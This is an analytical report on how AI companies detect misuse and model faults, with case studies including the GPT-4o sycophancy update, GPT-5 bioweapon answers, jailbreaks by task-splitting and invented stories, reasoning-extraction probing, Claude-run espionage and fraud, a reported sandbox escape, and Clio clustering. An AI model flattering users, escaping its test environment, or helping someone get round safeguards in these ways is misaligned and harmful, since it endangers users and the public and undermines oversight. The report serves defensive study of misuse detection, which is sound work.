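Internal detection can also come too late to prevent harm. A former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova, who used Claude to produce articles, spread false claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic found the account through its own detections but did not stop the activity until at least December, more than two months after the vote.

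Some users hardly hid what they were doing. According to OpenAI, a user in Cambodia who asked ChatGPT for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". In Bangladesh, a man ran a program called "fake_news_3.py" that asked Claude for invented news in batches of 15 headlines and three full stories. He used 29 accounts and produced at least 1,500 headlines. Any reviewer would have recognised these cases immediately, so the only difficulty was getting them in front of one, since a question about taxes would not normally trigger a classifier.

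A Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps, where they chatted with at least 25,000 real users during two weeks in April 2026. Claude ran about three in four of the apps' profiles, and hired workers appeared in video calls to make the apps look genuine. Anthropic found that the instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play and that no single conversation revealed the deception. Reviewers could therefore have read hundreds of these chats without recognising the fraud.

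In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, however, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user had revealed a serious illness, but still answered in character. Reviewers who could read the model's reasoning as well as its replies would have had a better chance of noticing the harm.

Very large operations should be easier to catch from the volume of their traffic. Alibaba's campaign to copy Claude's reasoning reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about one exchange per account every 100 seconds, day and night. Anthropic says that it looks for irregular activity of this kind, though it doesn't say what first led it to Alibaba. Stopping the campaign was apparently harder than noticing it. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another, and Anthropic counted more than 151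 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

### What 832 banned accounts had in common

Individual cases can't show whether misuse is changing overall. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) therefore analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a public database of hacking techniques run by the non-profit MITRE.

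Automated safeguards and investigators had found these accounts, but the paper doesn't give the number found by each. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail, so it probably contains more active or more thoroughly investigated users than a random sample would. It is still the broadest public data on how hackers use an AI company's models.

The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could result. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a hacker who has written working malware but not yet attacked anyone scores zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. This suits early warning because the company wants to know about the malware before it is used. They acknowledge that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

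The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase. But the researchers also saw more users asking for help inside networks they had already entered, such as with listing the accounts on a victim's system.

A company that tracked only the number of techniques per account would have missed this change, because the median was 16 in both halves of the year. The number of techniques was also a poor guide to which users were dangerous. Its correlation with the risk score was only 0.27, which means it accounted for about 7% of the variation. Technical skill, which investigators often rely on, was little better as a guide.

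The clearest example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Its operators received the maximum risk score of 100 although they used only 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk users. They stood out because they had built a system in which Claude carried out the attack stage by stage and chose each next step itself.

All 13,873 actions in the study fitted existing ATT&CK categories, but ATT&CK has no category for the behaviour that made the worst attackers dangerous. A person who reads the whole record should have an advantage over a metric here, since every part is familiar and only the combination is new. Guru and colleagues don't say who first recognised the behaviour in this campaign, or whether that person started from a flagged conversation.

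In response to the analysis, Anthropic updated its classifiers to look for the techniques that high-risk users favour, and is developing ways to detect attacks that a model runs largely by itself. Once these work, software will be able to count instances of a pattern that somebody first had to recognise.

### How new jailbreaks come to light

Jailbreaks differ from other misuse because anyone with an account can try one and see whether it works. A company can therefore learn about a new jailbreak from a public forum, a paid bug report or an outside tester, without seeing a criminal use it. Otherwise, the company has to notice the jailbreak in how people use the model.

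Bug reports and misuse can come from the same person. One of the hackers in the ShinyHunters cases claimed to have received rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the hacker had also broken into and extorted. These were flaws in ordinary software, but someone who sells an AI company a jailbreak could also have used it first. A company that pays for such a report learns that the jailbreak exists, but can't assume it has found out early.

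Anthropic gives an example of what monitoring can reveal. Claude's full reasoning is normally hidden, partly to stop other companies from training models on it. One AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different method of extracting the reasoning. Most of the methods failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger attack.

The test could have given early warning of the larger attack. Thousands of unusual failures in a short time should stand out in a count of refusals, but that count would omit the few requests that worked. To find those, a reviewer would have to read the neighbouring requests that Claude had answered. If Anthropic had done this before the larger attack began, it could have blocked the successful methods. Anthropic doesn't say when it noticed the test.

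A high refusal rate can also make safeguards look more reliable than they are. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware, but the safeguards were less reliable when the user divided the work into smaller tasks that looked harmless by themselves. Answering such a task doesn't count as a failure, so the refusal rate stays high.

In one case OpenAI saw, ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking hacker's direct requests for malware, so the hacker asked for pieces of code that also have legitimate uses and probably put them together elsewhere. OpenAI says it therefore looks for patterns in a user's behaviour rather than judging isolated exchanges. A reviewer who sees only the flagged exchange can't see those patterns.

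A Chinese user asked Claude for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, and Claude refused. When the user tried again with a different prompt, Claude produced instructions that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. In a related case, Claude helped over many sessions without objecting. Anthropic admitted that its safeguards had not worked consistently, and said it was using both cases to improve them and to train its models.

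A reviewer who checked what users did after a refusal could easily have found the first of these cases. In the second, Claude never refused, so a reviewer would have had to come across the conversations some other way and realise that it should have.

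## When expert readers and test scores disagree about a model

A hacker who splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces is using an existing model in a new way. Sometimes the model itself has changed, and users who ask the same things as last week get answers that nobody at the company expected. A change that testing before release did not show is a capability surprise. Misuse may follow once people discover what the model can do.

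A company can distinguish a capability surprise from new misuse of an unchanged model by giving the same requests to the model's previous version. Suppose a reviewer finds 30 conversations in which a chatbot helps people write convincing fake invoices. If the previous version writes equally convincing ones, the change is in how people use the model, whereas obvious nonsense would show that the model itself has changed. The company then has to check what its tests showed before release. If a test measured this ability and the company released the model anyway, it took a known risk, and the result was not a surprise. Some cases fall in between, because someone predicted or suspected the problem but no test score reflected it.

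The remedy also differs, because banning the 30 users won't stop the model from writing fake invoices for everyone else, so the company has to retrain, restrict or withdraw it. But a reviewer who judges users under the usage policy has little reason to ask whether the model has changed, and may not know which version wrote the reply.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made ChatGPT more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. By Sunday OpenAI realized that something was wrong, and late that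 night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's update had generally scored well on prepared prompts. OpenAI had also run A/B tests, in which it gives a small group of users the new version and compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had made many versions of the update and tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores on users. A version that staff called HH did best, as users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

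Experienced staff also talk to each new model at length before release, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh their impression against good scores. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and admitted a week later that this was the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how vague the testers' concern was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem there but never entered it in the formal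 test results. The difference matters because a company can quickly check a complaint that a model flatters users too much, but can do much less with a complaint that something feels off.

The A/B test was also less independent than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes this helped weaken the training signal that had limited sycophancy. It also measures these ratings in A/B tests. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings produces a model that flatters more, and that model then does better in a test that uses those ratings. OpenAI could therefore learn little from the good result about whether its testers were right.

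OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to stop a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification of them.

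Restoring the previous version, from late March, solved only part of the problem. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. A tester who compared HH only with the March version might have noticed the added flattery but accepted what was already there as normal.

The testers in this case knew in detail how OpenAI wanted its models to behave, and they could ask HH whatever they liked. A reviewer working through a queue reads what users happened to ask and usually looks for a user who broke a rule, whereas here the fault was in ChatGPT's replies. So the case can't show that a review queue would have caught the update, but it does show that people who read a model's replies can notice a fault in a model that scores well on tests. The testers noticed it at least three days before OpenAI changed anything, and their warning failed because the company trusted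 the scores more.

OpenAI later turned the testers' impression into a score. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports that GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a test of sycophancy and the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The test should catch a later update that makes ChatGPT flatter people again, but testers will still have to notice problems the test doesn't measure.

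### Answers about biology and poisons after GPT-5

A case made public in July 2026 is closer to a review queue because it involved real users' conversations after a release. The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025. Pearl (2026) writes in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that the newspaper's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons.

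Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI feared its models would soon be able to help people with limited scientific knowledge make dangerous weapons, unless it took precautions. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it treated the version that reasons before answering as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, which activated extra safeguards. The company said it was being cautious and had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

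After the release, employees kept finding problematic answers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises the newspaper's report. Some users received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. Experts on biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers, in the newspaper's words, "deadly accurate". The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다*, adds that not everyone who asked got such an answer and the exact number is not public. It is unclear whether the users were planning a crime or testing the chatbot.

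A classifier can count questions about poison, but the experts had the specialist knowledge needed to tell whether the answers were correct. This matters because one conversation with an accurate answer may well be more dangerous than a hundred with useless answers.

Even an expert who finds the instructions accurate may not know whether a novice could carry them out. Some scientists caution that creating a viable virus also takes specialised knowledge, equipment and repeated practice, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. An experiment can test this more directly. In an earlier study, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university course in biology to measure whether a model gave people better access to dangerous information than the internet did. But such a study takes time to organise,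 while an expert can read a flagged conversation the same day.

OpenAI had forecast GPT-5's knowledge of biology and rated the model accordingly, so this knowledge was not strictly a capability surprise. If anything was surprising, it was that users got this knowledge from the model despite the safeguards. According to the Korean report, some users got past the safeguards with invented stories. The report also says that OpenAI's internal checks had found that people might evade the safeguards in long conversations, but it doesn't say whether OpenAI found this before GPT-5's release.

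The Decoder reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025, although employees had kept finding such answers. OpenAI's published documents do not show this change. In its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025), OpenAI said it was continuing to treat GPT-5's successor as High risk in biology and chemistry. It gave the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the same rating for biology, "like other recent models".

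The lower rating may have been internal, or may have applied only to some versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes that model as the first of the faster Instant models to get the High rating, so the November rating presumably covered only GPT-5.1 Thinking. If OpenAI did lower a rating, new tests could have justified the change, but the employees' findings alone would have been a reason against it.

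OpenAI told the newspaper that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release and can detect and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. It suspended the users' accounts, but some of them already had their answers. It did not notify the authorities, though it says it does so when a danger is credible. Pearl points out that the newspaper did not fully explain how OpenAI detected the questions, so it is unclear whether reviewers were the first to notice them.

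### Whether a warning should stop a release

The argument for letting a qualitative warning stop a release is that experienced readers may notice something the tests don't cover, and theirs may be the only warning the company gets. A delay may last a few days or weeks, while a bad update reaches everyone who uses the product. In spring 2025, OpenAI estimated that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. On this view, the company should hold back a model until it understands what the readers noticed, and withdraw it if it is already in use.

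The main objection is that impressions are noisy. Suppose 20 testers try every update, and each has an independent 5% chance of feeling uneasy about a perfectly good one. About 64% of the good updates would get at least one objection. If a single objection could block a release, the company would delay most of its good updates, and managers would soon stop taking the testers seriously.

If the company required three objections before delaying an update, it would delay only about 8% of good updates. If each tester has a 30% chance of noticing a real fault, at least three would still object to about 96% of faulty updates. But these figures assume the testers judge independently. If they discuss the update on Slack first, one persuasive tester can talk two others into objecting, so the company should ask them to write down their verdicts before they talk.

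People can also be worse judges than software. OpenAI used a language model to count GPT-5's factual errors and had people check the same claims independently. The model grader and the people agreed 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did.

Sometimes readers are less worried than the scores suggest. The main version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o on a test for exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's researchers read the replies and judged the violations to be of low severity. They may well have been right, but a company that wants to launch a model has a reason to believe a reassuring impression more readily than a worrying one.

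Scores are noisy too, particularly for rare harms. OpenAI warned in its GPT-5.1 document that A/B tests are too small to measure such harms precisely. Suppose the current model gives a harmful reply in one conversation out of 5,000, and the test covers 10,000 conversations with the new version. The company should expect two harmful replies if the new version is no worse, and four if it is twice as bad. But a version that is no worse would still produce four or more about one time in seven.

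Scores can also contradict each other. On a set of difficult prepared conversations, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor at discouraging emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but it did better in A/B tests with real users. OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the A/B result.

A test score deserves more weight against an expert reader's impression when it measures what the reader noticed. For factual errors, people and software had judged the same claims, so OpenAI could compare their judgments directly and had reason to trust the software. In April 2025, no release test measured sycophancy, so HH's good scores on other tests were hardly evidence against the testers' impressions.

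When expert readers give a vague warning that test scores don't support, the company should usually run a quick new test. OpenAI could have put the same 200 questions to HH and the March version, and asked people who did not know which version wrote each reply to mark excessive praise. If they had marked 80 of HH's replies and 30 of the March version's, OpenAI would have had a measure of the testers' concern within a few days. Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

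If a model may be giving out dangerous biological instructions, a company might reasonably restrict it before seeing any test results, because the company can't take the instructions back once someone has them. But restrictions can also hinder legitimate research. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's executives told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. A temporary restriction on a few subjects would probably be easier to justify than withdrawing the whole model.

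*OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, which means doing only what it had permission to do.

### A record of every warning

Hindsight makes it hard to judge how good the testers' impressions are. OpenAI wrote about their unease because the April update failed. If the update had succeeded, the public would probably never have heard about the testers' unease.

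According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed their warning to OpenAI's top executives, who replied that tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments and attacked other organisations. The two employees seem to have been right, but colleagues may have sent equally urgent emails about dangers that never became real.

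Some warnings are hard to classify as right or wrong, even afterwards. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that David Relman, a biosecurity expert at Stanford, was horrified in 2025 when a chatbot told him how to plan a massacre. An AI company had hired him to test the chatbot before its release. His alarm could have been justified even if no attack ever follows.

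To find out how much warnings are worth, a company would have to log all of them with their outcomes, and also log the releases that nobody warned about. After 100 releases, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Serious problem followed | No serious problem followed |
|---|---|---|
| Testers objected | 4 | 19 |
| Testers did not object | 1 | 76 |

In this example, the testers were right in only 4 of their 23 objections, or 17%. But only one in 77 of the other releases went wrong, so a release was about 13 times as likely to cause a serious problem if testers had objected to it. A company that delayed every release they objected to would delay about five good ones for each bad one. Those delays would be well worth it if they prevented someone from building a weapon, but they might be too many if the worst likely outcome were an irritating tone.

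The April update belongs in the top left cell, and OpenAI has said too little about its other releases to fill in the other cells. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If its testers had felt uneasy about all five, their unease in April would have been very weak evidence of a problem.

The company should make the same table for its test scores. The April update would count as a failure in that table, because the tests had shown no sign of trouble and a serious problem followed. With both tables, the company could see whether impressions or scores had predicted problems better, and how often readers had noticed a problem that the tests missed.

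Testers would have to write down each warning in their own words before the release, and the company would have to store it with the model version and the scores at the time. The company should also decide in advance what counts as a serious problem and how long to wait for one to appear. Otherwise, after a failure, people could read almost anything into a note that a model felt slightly off. Georgetown Law asked for part of such a record when it listed open questions about the April update, including what testers and users had reported to OpenAI and what OpenAI had done about it.

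If a warning stops a release, the company won't learn whether the problem would have occurred. For milder faults, it could let informed volunteers try the blocked version. It could also occasionally include an old faulty version, such as HH, in the testers' work without telling them and count how many object.

The record would also grow slowly. If a company released five major updates a year and one in 20 had a serious fault, it would see one such fault every four years on average. It could learn faster by including small updates and narrower warnings, such as a warning that a new version gives worse advice about medication. It could also check every warning, whether or not the warning delays the release.

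## Software that searches for new patterns

Testers who know a model well can notice faults that no score measures, but they read very little of what users write. Software can process far more of it, group similar conversations, and show someone the groups, including ones nobody had thought to look for. If this works, a company has much less reason to rely on reviewers to notice new misuse.

### From conversations to labelled groups

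*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic searches for new patterns with its own models. Suppose forty accounts ask Claude to translate the same affectionate letter, and these requests are among 100,000 conversations Anthropic wants to examine.

First, a small language model summarises each conversation by answering a question, such as what the user wanted Claude to do. For the letters, the answer might be "translate a love letter".

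Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If "translate a love letter" becomes (0.9, 0.1), then "translate a romantic message" might become (0.8, 0.2) and "fix a bug in a program" might become (0.1, 0.9). The first two are √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14, apart. The first and third are √(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.13, apart.

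Clio then groups the embeddings into clusters with a standard method called k-means. An analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, which can be in the thousands. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres and assigns each summary to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its summaries and reassigns the summaries, repeating both steps until the clusters stop changing.

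A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and short description for the cluster. Clio also groups the clusters under broader headings, so an analyst can start with a few dozen themes and work down to the narrow ones. The analyst can colour a map of the clusters by measures such as how fast each is growing or how often Claude refused.

Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49 at 2024 prices. A reviewer who read one conversation a minute would need almost 1,700 hours.

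To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, it matched 84%. The researchers think accuracy was lower partly because Claude was evasive about such material and partly because some topics overlapped. Each topic had about 1,000 conversations on average, so the tests show that Clio handles large patterns well but provide little evidence about small ones.

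### What Clio found

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it keeps the very small clusters that it otherwise discards for privacy. A few authorised staff can also trace a suspicious cluster to the accounts behind it and read flagged conversations.

In one large cluster, many accounts asked Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Clio also drew attention to accounts reselling access to Claude.

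A reviewer who received the keyword requests one at a time would probably have closed them all, so the case is good evidence that software can reveal a pattern that reviewers would miss. But Anthropic already prohibited coordinated abuse, explicit content and reselling, so all three fit existing categories of harm. Before the 2024 US elections, staff also used Clio to look for unforeseen harms in conversations about politics. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, which the usage policy already banned. Tamkin and colleagues don't say how long any of this misuse had been going on, or when a metric would have revealed it.

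Clio can also expose mistakes in classifiers. The researchers had Claude rate conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the classifiers had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and had also wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. If a company stops flagging such requests, its reviewers have more time for other conversations.

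Claude's ratings agreed well with people's on a sample of 200 conversations. But if Claude doesn't recognise a new harm, it will give conversations involving that harm a low rating. If the classifiers pass them too, the comparison will show no disagreement to investigate.

### Patterns that form no cluster

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. K-means puts every conversation into some cluster, so three conversations about a new scam join whichever cluster is nearest. If the labelling model receives ten summaries from a cluster of 100 conversations, the chance that they include any of the three is about 27%. Even then, the model has to describe what the whole cluster has in common, so it would probably produce a title such as "translate personal letters", which doesn't mention the scam.

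Larger samples help if the company also increases the number of clusters. If a scam accounts for 5,000 of 500 million daily conversations, a sample of 100,000 contains one instance on average. A sample of five million contains about 50 and would cost about $2,400 at the same prices. Processing all 500 million would cost about $244,000 a day, which a large company might pay for some purposes. Human review of all of them would take more than a million reviewers if each person read one a minute.

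Software can also pick out the conversations that fit their clusters badly. *LeakSealer* (2025), a proposed defence against attacks on language models, selects these outliers for inspection, along with typical examples from each cluster. An outlier may be an attack or just an unexpected use of the model. If 1% of 100,000 conversations were outliers and only three of those mattered, a reviewer would have to read 1,000 conversations to find them. The reviewer could easily miss all three, because people often overlook rare targets.

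A summary can also leave out an important detail. Anthropic's staff checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. The summaries usually kept the more harmful requests, but that helps only if the model recognises the harm. Even an accurate summary can hide a scam, because Anthropic instructs the model to leave out private information, such as a bank account number that appears in all forty love letters.

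The patterns Clio can find also depend on the question its summaries answer. If they describe the task the user wanted help with, Clio would probably group a conversation like Allan Brooks's, in which he came to believe he had discovered a new mathematics, with ordinary questions about mathematics. Asking whether the chatbot was encouraging a false belief would separate them, but somebody would have to think of asking that. Analysts can also ask about users' prompting style, which might reveal a new jailbreak that many accounts share. Clustering therefore still requires analysts to guess what to look for, though the guess can be much looser than a classifier requires.

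Someone must then decide which clusters matter. Reviewing 1,000 clusters at two minutes each would take about 33 hours. An analyst could start with those that Claude rated most concerning, but a cluster of delighted users who think they have disproved established physics might rank near the bottom.

Starting with the clusters that are growing may be more useful. A cluster's size counts only one kind of conversation, so its growth can reveal a new pattern early. However, *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) reports that when a language model creates the categories, it produces different ones if the same data are shuffled, whereas k-means can give stable clusters. A cluster that seems new this week may therefore be an old one with a new title. The company can avoid this by assigning new conversations to last week's clusters and counting the conversations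 in each.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that several companies have built similar systems. Anthropic has renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights", and in August 2026 it presented a pilot programme that lets outside researchers run studies with it. These researchers may well ask questions that Anthropic's staff would not. But the version with full privacy protection removes small clusters, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations, so an outside researcher might never see the forty love letters. *CLIOPATRA* also shows that the protections can fail to keep private details from a user's chat hidden. If companies respond by removing more detail, outsiders will find it even harder to notice unusual patterns.

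### How OpenAI's investigators use software

In *Building the Future of AI*, Peyerl (2026), OpenAI's head of strategic intelligence and analysis, described a longer process in which clustering is one step. People first decide what to look for, based on the usage policy and their ideas about emerging threats. Classifiers that take little compute then scan very large amounts of data, and embeddings help find texts with similar meanings. Software clusters the results, and more capable models, called graders, assess them against a list of risks that the models often drafted themselves. Finally, a person decides whether to investigate, keep watching or leave the users alone.

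Peyerl's example was romantic advice. Many people ask ChatGPT for it, and a few of the requests amount to harassing a partner. Clustering helps the team find the cases in between, which a simple rule would handle badly.

The team is also building a group of AI agents that divide up an investigation. Some examine evidence from inside or outside the company, while others edit and verify. Ideally, investigators would wake up to a drafted report in their inbox. Peyerl said that such systems also find things investigators "had never thought about". This is plausible, but he gave no example or figures, so it's unclear how often the software finds something before a person does.

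If the classifiers run before the clustering step, new misuse that they miss may never reach that step, just as it may never reach a review queue. Clio usually avoids this problem by starting from an unfiltered sample.

OpenAI can partly make up for this limitation with outside knowledge. When a country introduces a new retirement scheme, for instance, scammers take advantage of people who are unsure how it works. An investigator who reads about the scheme in the news can direct the software to look for such scams before anyone has flagged one. The team also creates thousands of invented users and tests how OpenAI's models respond to them, which may reveal a form of misuse before a real user tries it.

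How much Peyerl would automate depends on the stakes. A person needs to check a case that may go to the police, but the company can handle fraud and scams at scale with much less human involvement. This is a sensible way to avoid false accusations, but it weakens early warning because people would read fewer fraud cases, and fraudsters often change their methods. If software closes 10,000 accounts for fraud, perhaps nobody will notice that 50 of them were running a new scheme. The company could have someone read a random sample of these cases.

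### Models that help reviewers

A model can also help with the review queue itself. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) proposed five ways to do this and tested four of them on 50,000 English comments that Google's reviewers had already judged. The set had 10,000 comments for each of four policies (hate speech, violent extremism, harassment and election misinformation) and 10,000 that broke no rule. The ranges in the table show how the results varied between policies.

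| Design | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filtering | Removes harmless items before people read them | Removed 85% to 99% of harmless comments and passed on 95% of violations |
| Rapid escalation | Acts on clear violations without waiting for a reviewer | Caught 49% to almost 100% of violations when 95% of its violation verdicts were correct |
| Autonomous rating | Decides every item | Agreed with reviewers on 90% to 98% of comments |
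| Validation | Sends an item to more reviewers if it disagrees with the first | Disagreed on 7.4% of comments |
| Assistance | Points reviewers to relevant passages | Tested only in a real queue |

The researchers themselves examined 400 of the disagreements and sided with the model in 34% to 49% of them, depending on the policy. In one case, the model had flagged the number 88, a Nazi code that the reviewer may have overlooked.

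They then tried the model on a real queue of user reports, about 90% of which were mistaken. For 30 days the model classified a sample of 2,700 reports without affecting the outcome. It could have removed 41.5% of the queue while keeping 95.1% of the violations. In a separate pilot, reviewers who volunteered worked for two weeks with the model's keywords highlighted in the text. Compared with the previous two weeks, the share of violations they caught rose by 9 percentage points, and the share of their violation verdicts that were correct rose by 11. Their reviews took about as long as before. The pilot had no separate control group, so practice or a change in the reports could explain part of the improvement.

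The filter could improve or weaken early warning. If it removes 41.5% of the queue, the same staff can read 1.7 times as large a share of the remaining items. They will then see a new scam more often as long as the filter passes on more than 58.5% of the scam's instances, a share it easily exceeds for known violations. But if it discards 80% of them because none of its instructions describe anything like the scam, reviewers will see the scam only about a third as often as before.

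Thomas and colleagues describe one reason this could happen, which they call concept lag. A model may not know about a recent attack or a new scam tactic because its training data predate it. They suggest including in the model's instructions similar comments that reviewers have already judged. In their tests this made the larger model more accurate for three of the four policies, though a single wrong verdict among the five examples could undo the benefit. The remedy also depends on somebody first recognising the new scam and labelling examples of it.

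These tests used models from Google's PaLM 2 family, and current models would probably make far fewer mistakes. They would also handle long texts better, which matters because accuracy fell as comments got longer, and half of the comments had 11 words or fewer. But the latest scams may still be too recent to appear in a newer model's training data.

### When models replace moderators

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside firms to enforce its rules and more on AI. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. That title refers to 90% of staff, but The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, describes a plan for models to take over more than 90% of reviews for some types of content by the end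 of the year.

Meta has some evidence that this improves enforcement. It told the Financial Times that its language models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. In May 2025 it had claimed only that models did better than people "for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*.

Early tests of the new systems are more relevant to early warning. The systems found 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving away their login details that no review team had caught. In another case, someone logged in to an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Meta says that each action would look harmless to a reviewer, but the software identified the combination as a threat. These results count against the idea that people are generally better than software at noticing what others have missed. They don't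 show that the software discovered a new kind of abuse, since criminals have been stealing passwords for decades. Meta doesn't say whether its review teams had seen the attempts and misjudged them or had never received them.

Meta considers AI better suited than people to areas where offenders constantly change their tactics, such as drug sales, and says the new systems can adapt to changing code words and slang. But in workshops that Kelley and colleagues held with 43 experts on online safety, one expert on child abuse images feared that offenders would move to a new type of image generator, forcing companies to rebuild their detection tools.

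Meta employees complained that the company was moving too fast and that the models blocked harmless posts, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Abuse that the models miss is harder to notice than harmless posts they block, particularly if Meta uses the same models to measure how much abuse remains. The lack of public examples of new patterns the models missed is therefore only weak evidence that they miss few.

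The models' training could make them less sensitive to new abuse. Heise reports that they learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. People mostly appeal when a platform has acted against them, so a model probably learns more from these decisions about wrongful removals than about abuse that nobody noticed. As reviewers make fewer decisions, the company also has fewer recent human judgments to train on.

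Software can apply the same standard to every post without getting tired, but this consistency can be a weakness when the misuse is new. If reviewers have an independent 20% chance of recognising a scam each time they read an instance of it, they have about an 89% chance of recognising it at least once in ten readings. But a model that overlooks the first instance will probably overlook nine similar ones for the same reason. The company could reduce this risk by using several different models, or by having people regularly read a random sample of the posts the models passed.

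Meta says that people will still make the most critical decisions, such as those on reports to the police and appeals against disabled accounts. These cases deserve a person's attention, but somebody has already recognised them as important, so they would not include a new scam that still looks like ordinary business correspondence.

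## Deciding when to report a dangerous user: the Tumbler Ridge case

Meta plans to have people decide what to report to the police. OpenAI's staff faced such a decision in June 2025, after software flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. She killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself.

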